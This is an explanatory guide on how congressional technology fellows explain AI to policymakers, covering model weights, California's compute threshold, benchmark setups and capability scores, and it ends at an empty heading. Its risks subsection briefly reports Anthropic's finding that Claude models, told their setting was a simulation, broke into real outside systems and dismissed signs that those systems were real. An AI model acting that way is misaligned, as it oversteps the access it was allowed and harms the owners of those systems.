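# Technologists as translators: explaining AI accurately to policymakers

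## What are technologists hired to do in congressional offices?

A congressional technology fellow has technical or scientific training and works for a member or committee of the US Congress for a fixed term, usually a year. An outside organisation usually pays the salary. TechCongress, the Horizon Fellowship, and the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) are three programmes that place fellows who work on artificial intelligence. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) also lists outside fellowships for health-policy specialists and child-development researchers.

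New fellows often hear that their value lies in translation, which means explaining technical knowledge accurately and in a form policymakers can use to make decisions. How well that advice fits depends on what their host offices need and how much time people there have to listen.

### Members, staffers and committees

Each of the 435 voting members of the House and 100 members of the Senate runs a personal office. According to Leadership Connect's *How to Climb the Hill*, the chief of staff manages the office's people and budget, the legislative director sets strategy for the policy team, and legislative assistants each handle a portfolio of subjects. These portfolios can be very wide. According to TechCongress (2026), Dhruv Kathuria, a 2025 fellow who stayed on as a legislative assistant to Representative Jan Schakowsky, covers labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications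 as well as emerging technology.

Congress divides its work by subject among committees. Each committee has its own staff, generally one group for the majority party and another for the minority. These staffers tend to know their subject better than anyone in a personal office because they work on little else. Committees hold hearings, where members question witnesses, and markups, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to advance it. Offices work so differently that TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* compares each one to a small business with its own culture and procedures.

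Fellows also have to distinguish laws from agency rules. A law is passed by both chambers and signed by the president. An agency rule is a binding regulation that an executive agency writes under a power granted by law, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments. Congress can settle a point in the law itself or leave it to an agency. The choice matters for a fast-moving technology because changing a technical threshold in a law takes another law, while an agency can revise its own rule. When the computer scientist and former Senate fellow Kiri Wagstaff reviewed federal AI regulation in February 2026 for *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, there was almost none. The clearest duty on companies in her list comes from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, real or computer-generated, within 48 hours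 of a request.

Four technical terms come up again and again in AI bills and briefings:

- A **model** is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, with no programmer writing out the rules.
- The model's **weights** are the numbers that training produces, and whoever holds them can run the model.
- **Compute** is the amount of calculation that it takes to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations.
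- An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or tends to do.

### Why Congress borrows its experts

Congress once employed its own technologists in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 and which produced about 750 reports over 23 years. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (June 2026), the head of a committee would ask for a study, the office's experts would write it, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators would approve it before release. The office answered some requests quickly, but its deeper analyses cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s, during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. Its last annual budget was $22 million, or about $45 million in today's money.

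Part of the job passed to the Government Accountability Office, the agency that audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center called Congress one of the most advised bodies in the world, but said it still lacked the capacity to deal with emerging technology. Nobody interviewed for a later Belfer Center report on scientists and engineers on Capitol Hill thought Congress had enough expertise of this kind. Offices lack someone on their own staff who can judge the advice they receive. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said staffers now come to him because "my boss wants to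 do something on AI", with no further direction.

Transformer reported that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap for such staffers, with messages that suit the companies. It also reported lobbying budgets for 2025 of $6 million for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, $16.5 million for Google and $26 million for Meta. The Google and Meta totals cover everything those firms lobby about, and nobody seems to have counted the briefings, so it is hard to tell how much of what staffers know about AI comes from the companies. The conflict of interest is clearer in Hammond's example of Nvidia, which employs many of the people who best understand chips and also makes its money selling chips under rules Congress writes.

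Congress could hire its own experts but doesn't. Kosar argues this is partly because voters assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians are willing to argue for more. Fellowships avoid this problem because the fellow's salary doesn't come out of the member's budget.

### Who pays, who chooses and for how long

In all three programmes, fellows join before finding an office. The programme provides some training, the fellows interview with offices, and the office directs their work once the placement begins.

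TechCongress is a nonprofit that works only with Congress. Its programme manager, Aleena Khan, reported in June 2026 in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that it had placed nearly 140 technologists there since 2015. Early-career fellows serve from January to October on a stipend worth $78,000 a year, and mid-career fellows serve through December. Fellows spend the first three weeks in orientation, with classes on procedure, memo writing and oversight letters, and the following weeks looking for an office, mostly on their own initiative.

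TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists fifteen fellows placed in 2026, ten in personal offices and five with committees. Eight work for Democrats and six for Republicans, while the remaining fellow is helping the House Appropriations Committee modernise how it tracks its own proceedings. Only nine have AI named among their subjects. The others work on subjects such as privacy, energy and export controls. One of them, in Representative Matt Van Epps' office, covers subjects ranging from the Space Force to education, so even a fellow hired as a specialist can end up with a generalist's portfolio.

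The Horizon Fellowship places its fellows more widely, in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its 2027 call, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), offers $130,000 for a twelve-month term to people with a doctorate or at least three years' experience, and upwards of $190,000 to senior fellows. A second term is possible. Fellows choose which hosts to approach, and most receive several offers. Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and early 2026 and was preparing 35 more, its largest cohort, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. These totals include fellows at think tanks and agencies, so they are not directly comparable with TechCongress's 140.

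Horizon is funded by philanthropy and says it takes no money from governments or corporations, according to fundsforNGOs. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that it received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from one foundation, Good Ventures. Horizon has also funded the other two programmes, with grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS recorded in Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The three are therefore financially linked, which matters to critics who object to where fellowship money comes from.

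Since 1973, AAAS has run the oldest and largest of the programmes, which takes scientists with doctorates and experienced engineers for a year. Most never work in Congress. Of the 148 fellows in the 2025–26 class, 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). The previous class had 281 fellows, according to AAAS's *Program History*. AAAS and the Moore Foundation sponsor some fellows, and scientific societies sponsor others. The American Institute of Physics, for instance, pays its fellows $91,000 a year. After a two-week orientation, the congressional fellows interview with offices and choose among them.

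More offices want fellows than can have them. Wagstaff put the numbers at 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings, and concluded that Congress is hungry for technical expertise. If each opening was for one person, about three in five went unfilled. But her figure covers fellows in every branch of science, and an office has reason to ask for a capable full-time worker paid by someone else, whatever that person's field. The shortage is therefore weaker evidence of demand for technical explanation than it looks.

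### The AI cohort of 2023

In the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, AAAS recruited six AI fellows for Congress and called them the Rapid Response cohort. Wagstaff, who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory applying machine learning to space exploration, interviewed over Zoom on 15 August, received an offer on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August. The other five were Cynthia Bailey of Stanford; Serena Booth, who had worked at Google; Soribel Feliz, who had worked at Microsoft, Meta and the State Department; Eoghan Stafford of the Centre for the Governance of AI; and Rebecca Voglewede, who came from a national institute for research on deafness. Several of them were not computer scientists by career. The group has since become a standing part of the programme, called the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, and Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application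 Is Now Open* (2025) announced that applicants for 2026–27 could apply to it directly.

Wagstaff joined the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. She analysed proposed bills on AI, NASA, commercial space and aviation for him. She met constituents, companies and federal agencies to hear what they wanted, and trained the office's staff to use AI. She also listed ideas for new legislation and worked with a team to develop the ones Kelly said he cared about. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would have the Secretary of Commerce draw up a national strategy and run a public campaign to teach people what AI can and cannot do. Kelly introduced it with Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, on 30 July 2024, eleven months after Wagstaff's flight. A House version followed in September, and in May 2025 the sponsors reintroduced the bill, combined with another on AI education.

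That is a good result for a year's work. TechCongress warns applicants that fellows rarely see a bill become law during their term, and it prefers to judge a fellowship by what the fellow learns. Wagstaff's technical knowledge went into the list of ideas and the drafting. The senator made a choice before the drafting began, and afterwards there was a lot of work to find allies, which a doctorate in machine learning doesn't particularly prepare someone to do.

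### Five minutes for a question and its answer

TechCongress' selection criteria include "tech-translation" skills, and applicants must be able to explain technology to people who know little about it. But TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists educating members and staff as just one duty alongside the ordinary staff work of research, writing legislation, preparing hearings and investigations, and building coalitions. The American Geophysical Union (AGU) likewise reports that its fellows have done every kind of work that permanent staffers do, including writing press releases and speeches.

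In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, the roboticist Anna Nickelson describes spending 2025 on the team that handled Commerce Committee business for Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat. Committee activity took up most of her time. For each hearing or markup the senator planned to attend, the team spent two to five days preparing a briefing memo of a few pages. They researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, and reviewed the senator's past statements and actions on the subject. Then they wrote questions that he could ask, and the witness could answer, within the five minutes each senator gets. Luján was also the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the subcommittee on telecommunications and media. For that subcommittee's hearings, the team also wrote his opening statement and helped choose and prepare the minority's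 witness.

Nickelson's year was probably busier than most. The committee met almost every week, and it was on its twelfth markup when a fellow elsewhere was looking forward to a first. She warns that no two fellows have much the same experience, but the five-minute limit applied to every senator on the committee.

Five minutes of questioning allows for about 750 words at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, and the witness will use many of them. A question that needs two minutes of background leaves three for the reply and any follow-up. The senator has time for perhaps one technical idea, and must be able to state it correctly aloud without notes on how neural networks work. A witness who would rather not answer can talk until the time runs out, so a question that calls for a number or a yes is more useful than an invitation to discuss.

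Technical background may get a page or less of the memo, because the witnesses' histories, the constituents' views and the senator's record also have to fit in its few pages. An OTA study could commission new analysis, but a fellow with two to five days has to work from what she already knows or can check in that time. Someone else will be speaking when her explanation is used, and a caveat further down the page can easily be lost between the memo and the question. If a claim about an AI system holds only under certain conditions, it is therefore safest to state them in the same sentence as the claim.

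Other parts of the job leave more room for technical knowledge. Nickelson worked on bills with offices of both parties, wrote oversight letters and sat in on closed meetings with chief executives. She could explain to colleagues why companies spend millions on protecting model weights, which she calls "a bunch of numbers". She could also ask lobbyists technical questions, and their answers sometimes showed that a company was not really trying to solve the problem it had come to discuss. To do this, she had to understand the technology well enough to recognize a good answer, but she did not have to explain it to anyone.

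## How does a fellow make a technical point useful to a legislator?

By 2018 TechCongress had placed only three small classes of fellows, and its founder, Travis Moore, wanted to know what made them useful to their offices. For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) interviewed ten fellows and seven of the senior staffers who supervised them, four Democrats and three Republicans. The fellows worked on subjects such as encryption, drones, health records and government hacking, years before ChatGPT. Shorr said he was not looking for weaknesses in the programme, but he heard from the supervisors of all but two of the fellows, so he did not rely only on the fellows' opinions of themselves.

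### What the early fellows did

Seven of the ten fellows had worked on letters from members to federal agencies or companies, six had prepared hearings, and five had joined meetings with visitors to the office. Only two had worked on bills. Letters were popular because they are quick and newcomers can learn to write them, but the fellows disagreed about how much letters achieve. One said that letters "shame the recipients" into acting, while another thought that an office that really cared about a problem should legislate.

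Bills take longer and are much harder to pass, so some fellows looked for alternatives. One wrote amendments to bills that already had a decent chance of passing. Another called offices that were pushing technology proposals the fellow thought misguided and persuaded some to drop them.

Shorr found that fellows were especially useful in private meetings with visitors, where they acted as "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors". Some committee offices see an almost constant stream of lobbyists and company representatives. When a visitor says that something is technically impossible, most staffers can't tell whether that is true. A fellow often can, and a private meeting allows time for follow-up questions. Fellows and supervisors both told Shorr how much this helped. Afterwards, the fellow may only need to tell the office that the claim was wrong and why, as with Nickelson's questions to lobbyists.

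### Three steps and a political filter

One of the fellows described the job to Shorr as a series of steps:

1. Find out what the member is interested in.
2. Work out where the technology, and the fellow's own knowledge of it, meets that interest.
3. Settle on something useful that nobody else is doing.

Committee assignments are a good place to start, because they were the main reason seven of the ten offices had taken a fellow. The second step rules out most of what a fellow knows, because engineers and scientists know far more about their subject than an office can use. The third step rules out work that lobbyists, think tanks and colleagues are already doing. Supervisors said a fellow should also look beyond the member's existing interests. One said the most successful fellows push their offices a little, since they can see opportunities in subjects that senior staff don't know well.

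Another supervisor thought that fellows often lack a "political filter". A proposal may be a real improvement and still be a poor use of the member's time if nobody will notice it. This supervisor wanted fellows to ask whether people back home would care if they read about it in the local paper, and whether the office could make them understand it. The supervisor said that part of the job is "putting things in relatable terms". But some technical problems that matter a great deal will never make the local paper, and a fellow who applies the filter too strictly will drop subjects that nobody else in the office can raise.

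In *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy*, Genasci Smith describes three-minute briefings to Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, during her summer as a legislative fellow. She had to turn long technical papers into recommendations, so she looked for an agency's authority, a standard, a budget or a deadline that the senator's team could change.

### A worked example: model weights

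Nickelson's example of companies spending millions to protect model weights is a good test of the three steps, because the spending looks absurd to someone who has just learned that weights are only numbers. The wordings below are illustrations, not Nickelson's own.

A plain explanation could go like this:

> "A company spends a fortune training an AI model, and the result is a very long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the list and has enough of the right chips can run the model without paying for the training."

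The explanation works by comparing the cost of making the weights with the cost of copying them. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. The senator doesn't need to know how training works or what each weight does. But the explanation does need the condition about chips, because a thief with a laptop could not run a model of that size.

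The explanation is true but gives the senator no particular reason to care. Luján's state, New Mexico, has both private employers and two nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia. A version for employers might be:

> "If a manufacturer in our state pays to train a model on its own production records, the weights are what it paid for. A competitor who copies the weights gets the benefit without paying for the training."

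This is true only of a business that has its own model weights. A company that rents a model over the internet has none to lose, and if every large employer in the state does that, the senator would be describing a problem his constituents don't have. Before he uses the line, someone has to call a few employers and ask how they use AI. The fellow is probably the only person in the office who would know to ask, so the calls would make a good third step.

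A version for national security might be:

> "If a foreign government steals the weights of an advanced American model, it can run the model on its own chips and remove the safeguards, and the company can't switch the stolen copy off."

A thief who stole the weights would still not have caught up with the American company, because the thief would have only one model, which newer ones will overtake, and would not have the people and methods that produced it. A well-briefed senator may also ask why anyone guards weights when some companies choose to publish theirs. The argument for protection applies to models that a company keeps private, either because it earns money by renting them out or because they can do things that the free ones can't.

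At a hearing, the same point has to become a question:

> "Your model's weights are stored as files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model. How many people at your company could copy the files today without a second person's approval?"

The question takes about fourteen seconds to read aloud, and its answer is a number. The fellow chose not to ask about security spending because a company can spend millions and still let hundreds of employees copy the files. Most of the fellow's technical knowledge went into choosing what to ask about, and very little of it shows in the wording. If a witness has good reason not to answer in public, the senator can ask for the number in writing or in a closed briefing.

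If the answer is worrying, the office needs a way to act on it. The Commerce Committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so one option is a bill or a letter asking the institute to write a security standard for stored weights.

### Do legislators respond to local figures?

Legislators say they agree with the advice to tie a point to their own state. In a 2017 survey, 475 state legislators rated local relevance and economic evidence as extremely important in materials about mental health and substance use, and Republicans were especially likely to do so. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, tested what legislators do when they receive such material by email.

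The researchers emailed state legislators about child abuse, neglect and other harmful childhood experiences, which raise the risk of mental illness and addiction in adulthood. They wrote three versions of the email and randomly assigned each of the fifty states to one. The first gave national figures on how common these experiences are, the second gave figures for the legislator's own state, and the third gave the state figures along with what the problem costs the state's public services. Every email linked to a one-page policy brief. The researchers sent the emails to 6,509 legislators in two rounds, two weeks apart.

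| Version of the email | Share who opened the first email |
|---|---|
| National figures | 18.5% |
| State figures | 14.8% |
| State figures and state costs | 22.8% |

Adding state costs to the state figures raised the open rate by eight percentage points. But emails with state figures alone did worse than those with national figures, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The emails with state costs did better only among Democrats. Republicans had been more interested in such evidence in the survey, but they opened these emails no more often than the others.

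Even the overall result is less firm than the number of legislators suggests. Purtle and colleagues randomised whole states so that legislators in the same state wouldn't share different versions with each other, which left only about seventeen states for each version. The differences were no longer statistically significant when the researchers' models accounted for how much legislators in the same state have in common.

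Opening an email is also a small step that depends mostly on the subject line, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the legislator or a staffer had opened it. The version with costs did not lead more people to click through to the brief or ask to talk to a researcher, and it had mixed effects on what legislators posted on social media.

The trial used unsolicited emails from a university to state legislatures, about a subject far from AI. A congressional fellow writes for a member who has a reason to read the memo, so the trial is weak evidence about briefings inside the office. It is more relevant to a fellow writing to other offices in search of co-sponsors. A fellow in a Democratic office who wants a Republican partner should not assume that a figure for the cost to the Republican's state will be persuasive.

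Genasci Smith noticed that Senate offices pay close attention to how many letters, calls and meetings they get on a subject, and thought that this changes their priorities. One manufacturer that is worried about its weights and willing to call the senator may therefore be more persuasive than a statewide figure, although Purtle and colleagues did not test this comparison.

### From a list of ideas to a bill

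Wagstaff's work on the Consumers LEARN AI Act followed the three steps in a slightly different order. Senator Kelly picked the subject from Wagstaff's list of ideas, so she didn't have to guess what he cared about.

This bill addresses a technical fact: AI systems can make things up in fluent, convincing prose. In her 2026 talk, Wagstaff explained the danger through lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. One group of lawyers said in 2023 that they had failed to believe technology could do this. By early 2026, a public database listed 891 legal decisions that mentioned such problems. Wagstaff pointed out that the lawyers' clients are harmed too. Her example applies the supervisor's advice to use relatable terms, because many voters who don't care how a language model produces text can imagine hiring a lawyer.

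The bill barely covers how AI works. It calls for a national strategy, a public campaign in several languages, and guidance on particular uses such as personal finance, health care recommendations and running a business. Wagstaff's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work* describes a team effort to research and draft the bill and to build support for it in the Senate, in the House and outside Congress.

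Wagstaff's placement ran through August 2024, according to Oregon State University, where she teaches, so others had to take over work on the idea within weeks of the bill's introduction. The Senate bill, S. 4838, and its House version, H.R. 9673, both lapsed when the two-year Congress ended, as all unfinished bills do. In 2025, the four senators who had led S. 4838 and an AI education bill, S. 4596, together introduced S. 1699, which merged the two.

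The bill is not on Wagstaff's list of the AI provisions that Congress had enacted by February 2026. The idea was clear enough to survive her departure and win over the sponsors of a competing bill. But a bill to teach people about AI is among the easiest to support because it imposes no duties on companies, so it is a weaker test of what explanation can achieve than a bill with opponents would be.

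### Translator or activist?

One of the fellows Shorr interviewed, among the most experienced in policy, disagreed that Congress mainly needs staffers who can speak the language of technology. This fellow credited the placement's success to being "an activist more than a technologist", not to being able to "translate from nerd into lawyer". The work required thinking strategically and breaking problems into manageable pieces. On this view, an engineer's deep expertise goes beyond what an office can use, and is useless without a sense of what is practical. Someone who thought this way about model weights would spend less time explaining them, and would want to know who will oppose a security standard, which Republican might sponsor it, and which bill likely to pass this year could include it.

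Shorr thought the argument had limits. Another fellow told him about being at cross-purposes with two other TechCongress fellows, one current and one former, on an issue in his own field. The experience made him more cautious about subjects he didn't know first-hand. If technologists can get each other's specialities wrong, an office can't rely on political skill and a general feel for technology. The activist also conceded that there aren't enough technologists with policy experience to fill a programme. Shorr suggested including one or two in each class, who could mentor the rest.

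The interviews can't show how much the activist's technical training mattered, because TechCongress chose all ten fellows for their technical skills and Shorr had no activists without such skills for comparison. The activist was also an engineer, and may have taken for granted knowledge that colleagues in the office lacked.

Part of the disagreement is about what "translation" means. In a TechCongress article advising engineers, the organization's communications intern Emmy Ly first uses the word to mean putting technical ideas into accessible language, and later to mean turning complex ideas into decisions that serve the public. The activist was objecting to the first meaning.

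Neil Chilson, a software engineer turned lawyer and former acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, told the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* in May 2026 that technologists in policy need "a translation ability". In his account, research solves technical problems, but solving political problems takes coalitions and a connection to what people want. The translator has to connect the technical origin of a problem to whatever will persuade people to adopt a solution. Without that link, he said, lawmakers adopt measures that are politically satisfying but technically unsound, or technologists give explanations unrelated to the harms people see around them.

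Chilson thinks clear explanation helps to convince people but isn't enough, because a listener may not be seeking the truth the way an engineer is. He has seen people from the AI community propose state laws without considering how others will read them. When he warns them that a state attorney general might interpret "AI" differently from the bill's drafters, they ask why the attorney general wouldn't use the meaning everyone knows. He answers that attorneys general have different motives. A fellow therefore also has to explain to technologists how officials might interpret and apply a legal definition.

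Chilson knows of no good curriculum for this and thinks some of it comes only with experience. A fellow who came to Congress knowing nothing about policymaking told Shorr much the same. At first, the endless conversations looked to the fellow like people pretending to work. Later, the fellow saw that staffers were gathering competing views and thinking them through together before advising someone with great power to make decisions. Booth was in the same AAAS cohort as Wagstaff and worked for the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee. Her talk, *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, explains how the federal government works and how legislation differs from regulation before it turns to technology.

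Chilson and the activist agree that a good explanation won't pass a bill by itself. They disagree about how much technical knowledge matters, which seems to depend on the task. It matters little for finding co-sponsors. But when a lobbyist says a security measure can't be built, an activist without technical training can't tell whether that's true.

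## How can AI be explained plainly without overstating or understating it?

The explanation of model weights in the previous section was true only with a condition about chips, and most technical claims about AI have a similar condition. A fellow who leaves it out usually overclaims, which means stating more than the evidence supports or sounding more certain than it allows. A fellow can also understate a result by burying it in caveats or by quoting a score that newer models have surpassed. The five cases below include both errors. The indented wordings are illustrations.

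### Compute

California's main law on advanced AI is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A staffer in a hurry might shorten this to:

> "California regulates AI models that are powerful enough to be dangerous."

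The threshold measures neither power nor danger. A better version is:

> "California's law covers companies that train very large AI models. It measures their size by the amount of calculation used in training, which is a rough guide to what a model can do. The companies have to report serious safety incidents, and the biggest companies have to publish safety plans."

A fellow can estimate the amount of calculation from two numbers. Developers break training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about six operations for every parameter (another name for a weight) that the model uses: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight. So:

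operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count when estimating training operations. Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold of 10^26. Using 40 trillion tokens brings the total to 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold. At 40% of their top speed, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about three months to do 10^26 operations.

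The formula covers only the original training run. California also counts fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and other material changes. The smaller model would cross the threshold if these later stages used a little over a ninth as much compute as the original run. A fellow who forgot them could wrongly tell a senator that the law doesn't apply to a company.

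The count also doesn't show how capable a model is. The two models in the example would probably perform much alike, though only one is a frontier model. Better data and methods make a model more capable for the same amount of compute, and a model can often do better by using more compute when it answers, which doesn't count toward the threshold. The legislators knew the threshold was imperfect. They wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and they wrote in the bill's findings that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need another law.

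Explanations can just as easily understate what the threshold covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the threshold "several orders of magnitude" above the current generation of models, so that no model meets it. This is almost certainly wrong, and a staffer who trusted it would think the law applied to nobody. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so models three orders below the threshold of 10^26 operations would use about 10^23. OpenAI reported about 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 in 2020, and the research institute Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had passed 10^26 by early 2025. A statement in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill also describes companies at the threshold as already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

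### Evaluations

OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 launch announcement, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested the model in two ways. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal software, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup uses features designed by the model's developer, which preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, where it still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none".

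Many readers then saw 99.9% next to the 7.8% that an older OpenAI model had scored on the standard setup. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published this comparison itself. On the standard setup, the newer model scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times the older model's score. OpenAI had shown how much the setup matters in July, when its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that changing two settings had raised the older model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

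The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. An accurate sentence about it needs both figures:

> "OpenAI's model got a perfect score on a test of unfamiliar puzzle games when it ran with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. With the basic software that the testers give every model, it scored 70%."

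ARC Prize reports the two figures separately because they "answer different evaluation questions", so neither is the "real" one. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, while the adapted one is better for judging what a customer or an attacker could get out of the model, since any developer can use the same features. The choice can even change who is ahead, so a senator who asks which company leads could get either answer from the same testers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard setup, well above GPT-6.2 Astra, but ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't name the setup, lists Fable at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%.

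A perfect score on these games also doesn't mean the model will do as well at other tasks. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and that it isn't claiming the model has general human-level intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that the same model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

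Descriptions of AI test results can also leave out how often a model had to get the answer right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates add up. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right each time, it would be right five times in a row only 86% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

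*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates two kinds of stability: whether a model gives the same answer when the same prompt is run again, and whether it does so when irrelevant details of the prompt change. A benchmark without this stability doesn't predict a model's behaviour even within the test. For an agency that wants to use AI to answer questions about benefits, the 86% figure for changed prompts is more relevant than the 97% for repeated prompts, because thousands of people will ask the same thing in different words.

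### Capabilities

Some accurate sentences become misleading within months. In October 2025, a fellow could truthfully have written:

> "The best AI agent fails at more than 97% of freelance projects."

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Reviewers judged the best agent's work at least as good as the professional's on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable had scored 41.3%. A fellow who reused the 2.5% figure for a hearing that month would have understated the best score by a factor of more than sixteen.

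The new figure invites the opposite mistake, that AI can now do 41% of jobs. The index counts finished projects. A job also involves deciding what needs doing, dealing with clients and colleagues, and fixing what went wrong. The score isn't a share of the economy or a forecast of unemployment either. An accurate version is:

> "In November 2026, the best AI agent did 41% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. Thirteen months earlier, the best agent managed 2.5%."

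The words "the best AI agent" matter too, because Anthropic's table lists about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An employer using either would get acceptable work at about half the headline rate.

ARC-AGI-3 scores went out of date even faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both leading models. A memo from that spring was useless by autumn. The simplest protection is to put the month and the model's name in the same sentence as the score, so that anyone who reuses the memo can see how old the score is.

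### Risks

Statements about risk often run together what people observed, what they inferred from it and what they expect to happen next. Anthropic (September 2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been working under instructions that described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Two short versions are easy to imagine:

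> "AI models escaped from the lab and attacked outside companies."

> "A technical error sent a test to the wrong computers."

The first implies that the models set out to escape. The second leaves out what the models did, which Anthropic judged to be misaligned. The company concluded that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and it found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Those are inferences, and a company drew them about its own product. A fairer version keeps the parts separate:

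> "In four cases, Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but they were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic thinks the models dismissed signs that the systems were real. Some people predict that stronger models will do more damage."

Forecasts need at least as much care, because two dates that seem to conflict may refer to different events. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported median dates of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in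 every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Those medians assume that such AI arrives this century.

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different milestones, but a senator who hears only the years could think they are for the same one. AI could replace the best AI researchers well before it outdoes nearly all lawyers, accountants and teachers. The different milestones don't explain the whole 23-year gap, though. The AI Futures Project also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a milestone at least as demanding as the institute's. So a fellow should explain both definitions and say that the two groups also disagree about timing.

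Fear of sounding alarmist can lead people to understate risks. In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, held 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by hath and Wasil (under the pen name Orpheus), describes these meetings. Wasil had expected talk of extinction to sound like science fiction to staffers, but most were open-minded. They were grateful to have someone answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones.

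Wasil usually listed loss of control over AI among other threats and rarely made it the main point, but in hindsight would have emphasised it more. Many staffers in the meetings were worried and glad that someone else was working on the problem, but had no plans to work on it themselves. Only about four cared a lot about extinction risk and were also in a position to help move a bill. Many staffers asked for draft legislation, which Wasil didn't have.

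ControlAI, a campaign group, reported something similar from the UK. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez describes briefing members of Parliament and of the devolved legislatures, and says very few were up to date on AI. Both accounts come from advocates judging their own meetings, and Wasil warns that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors. Neither account includes a test of what the listeners understood afterwards.

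### Law

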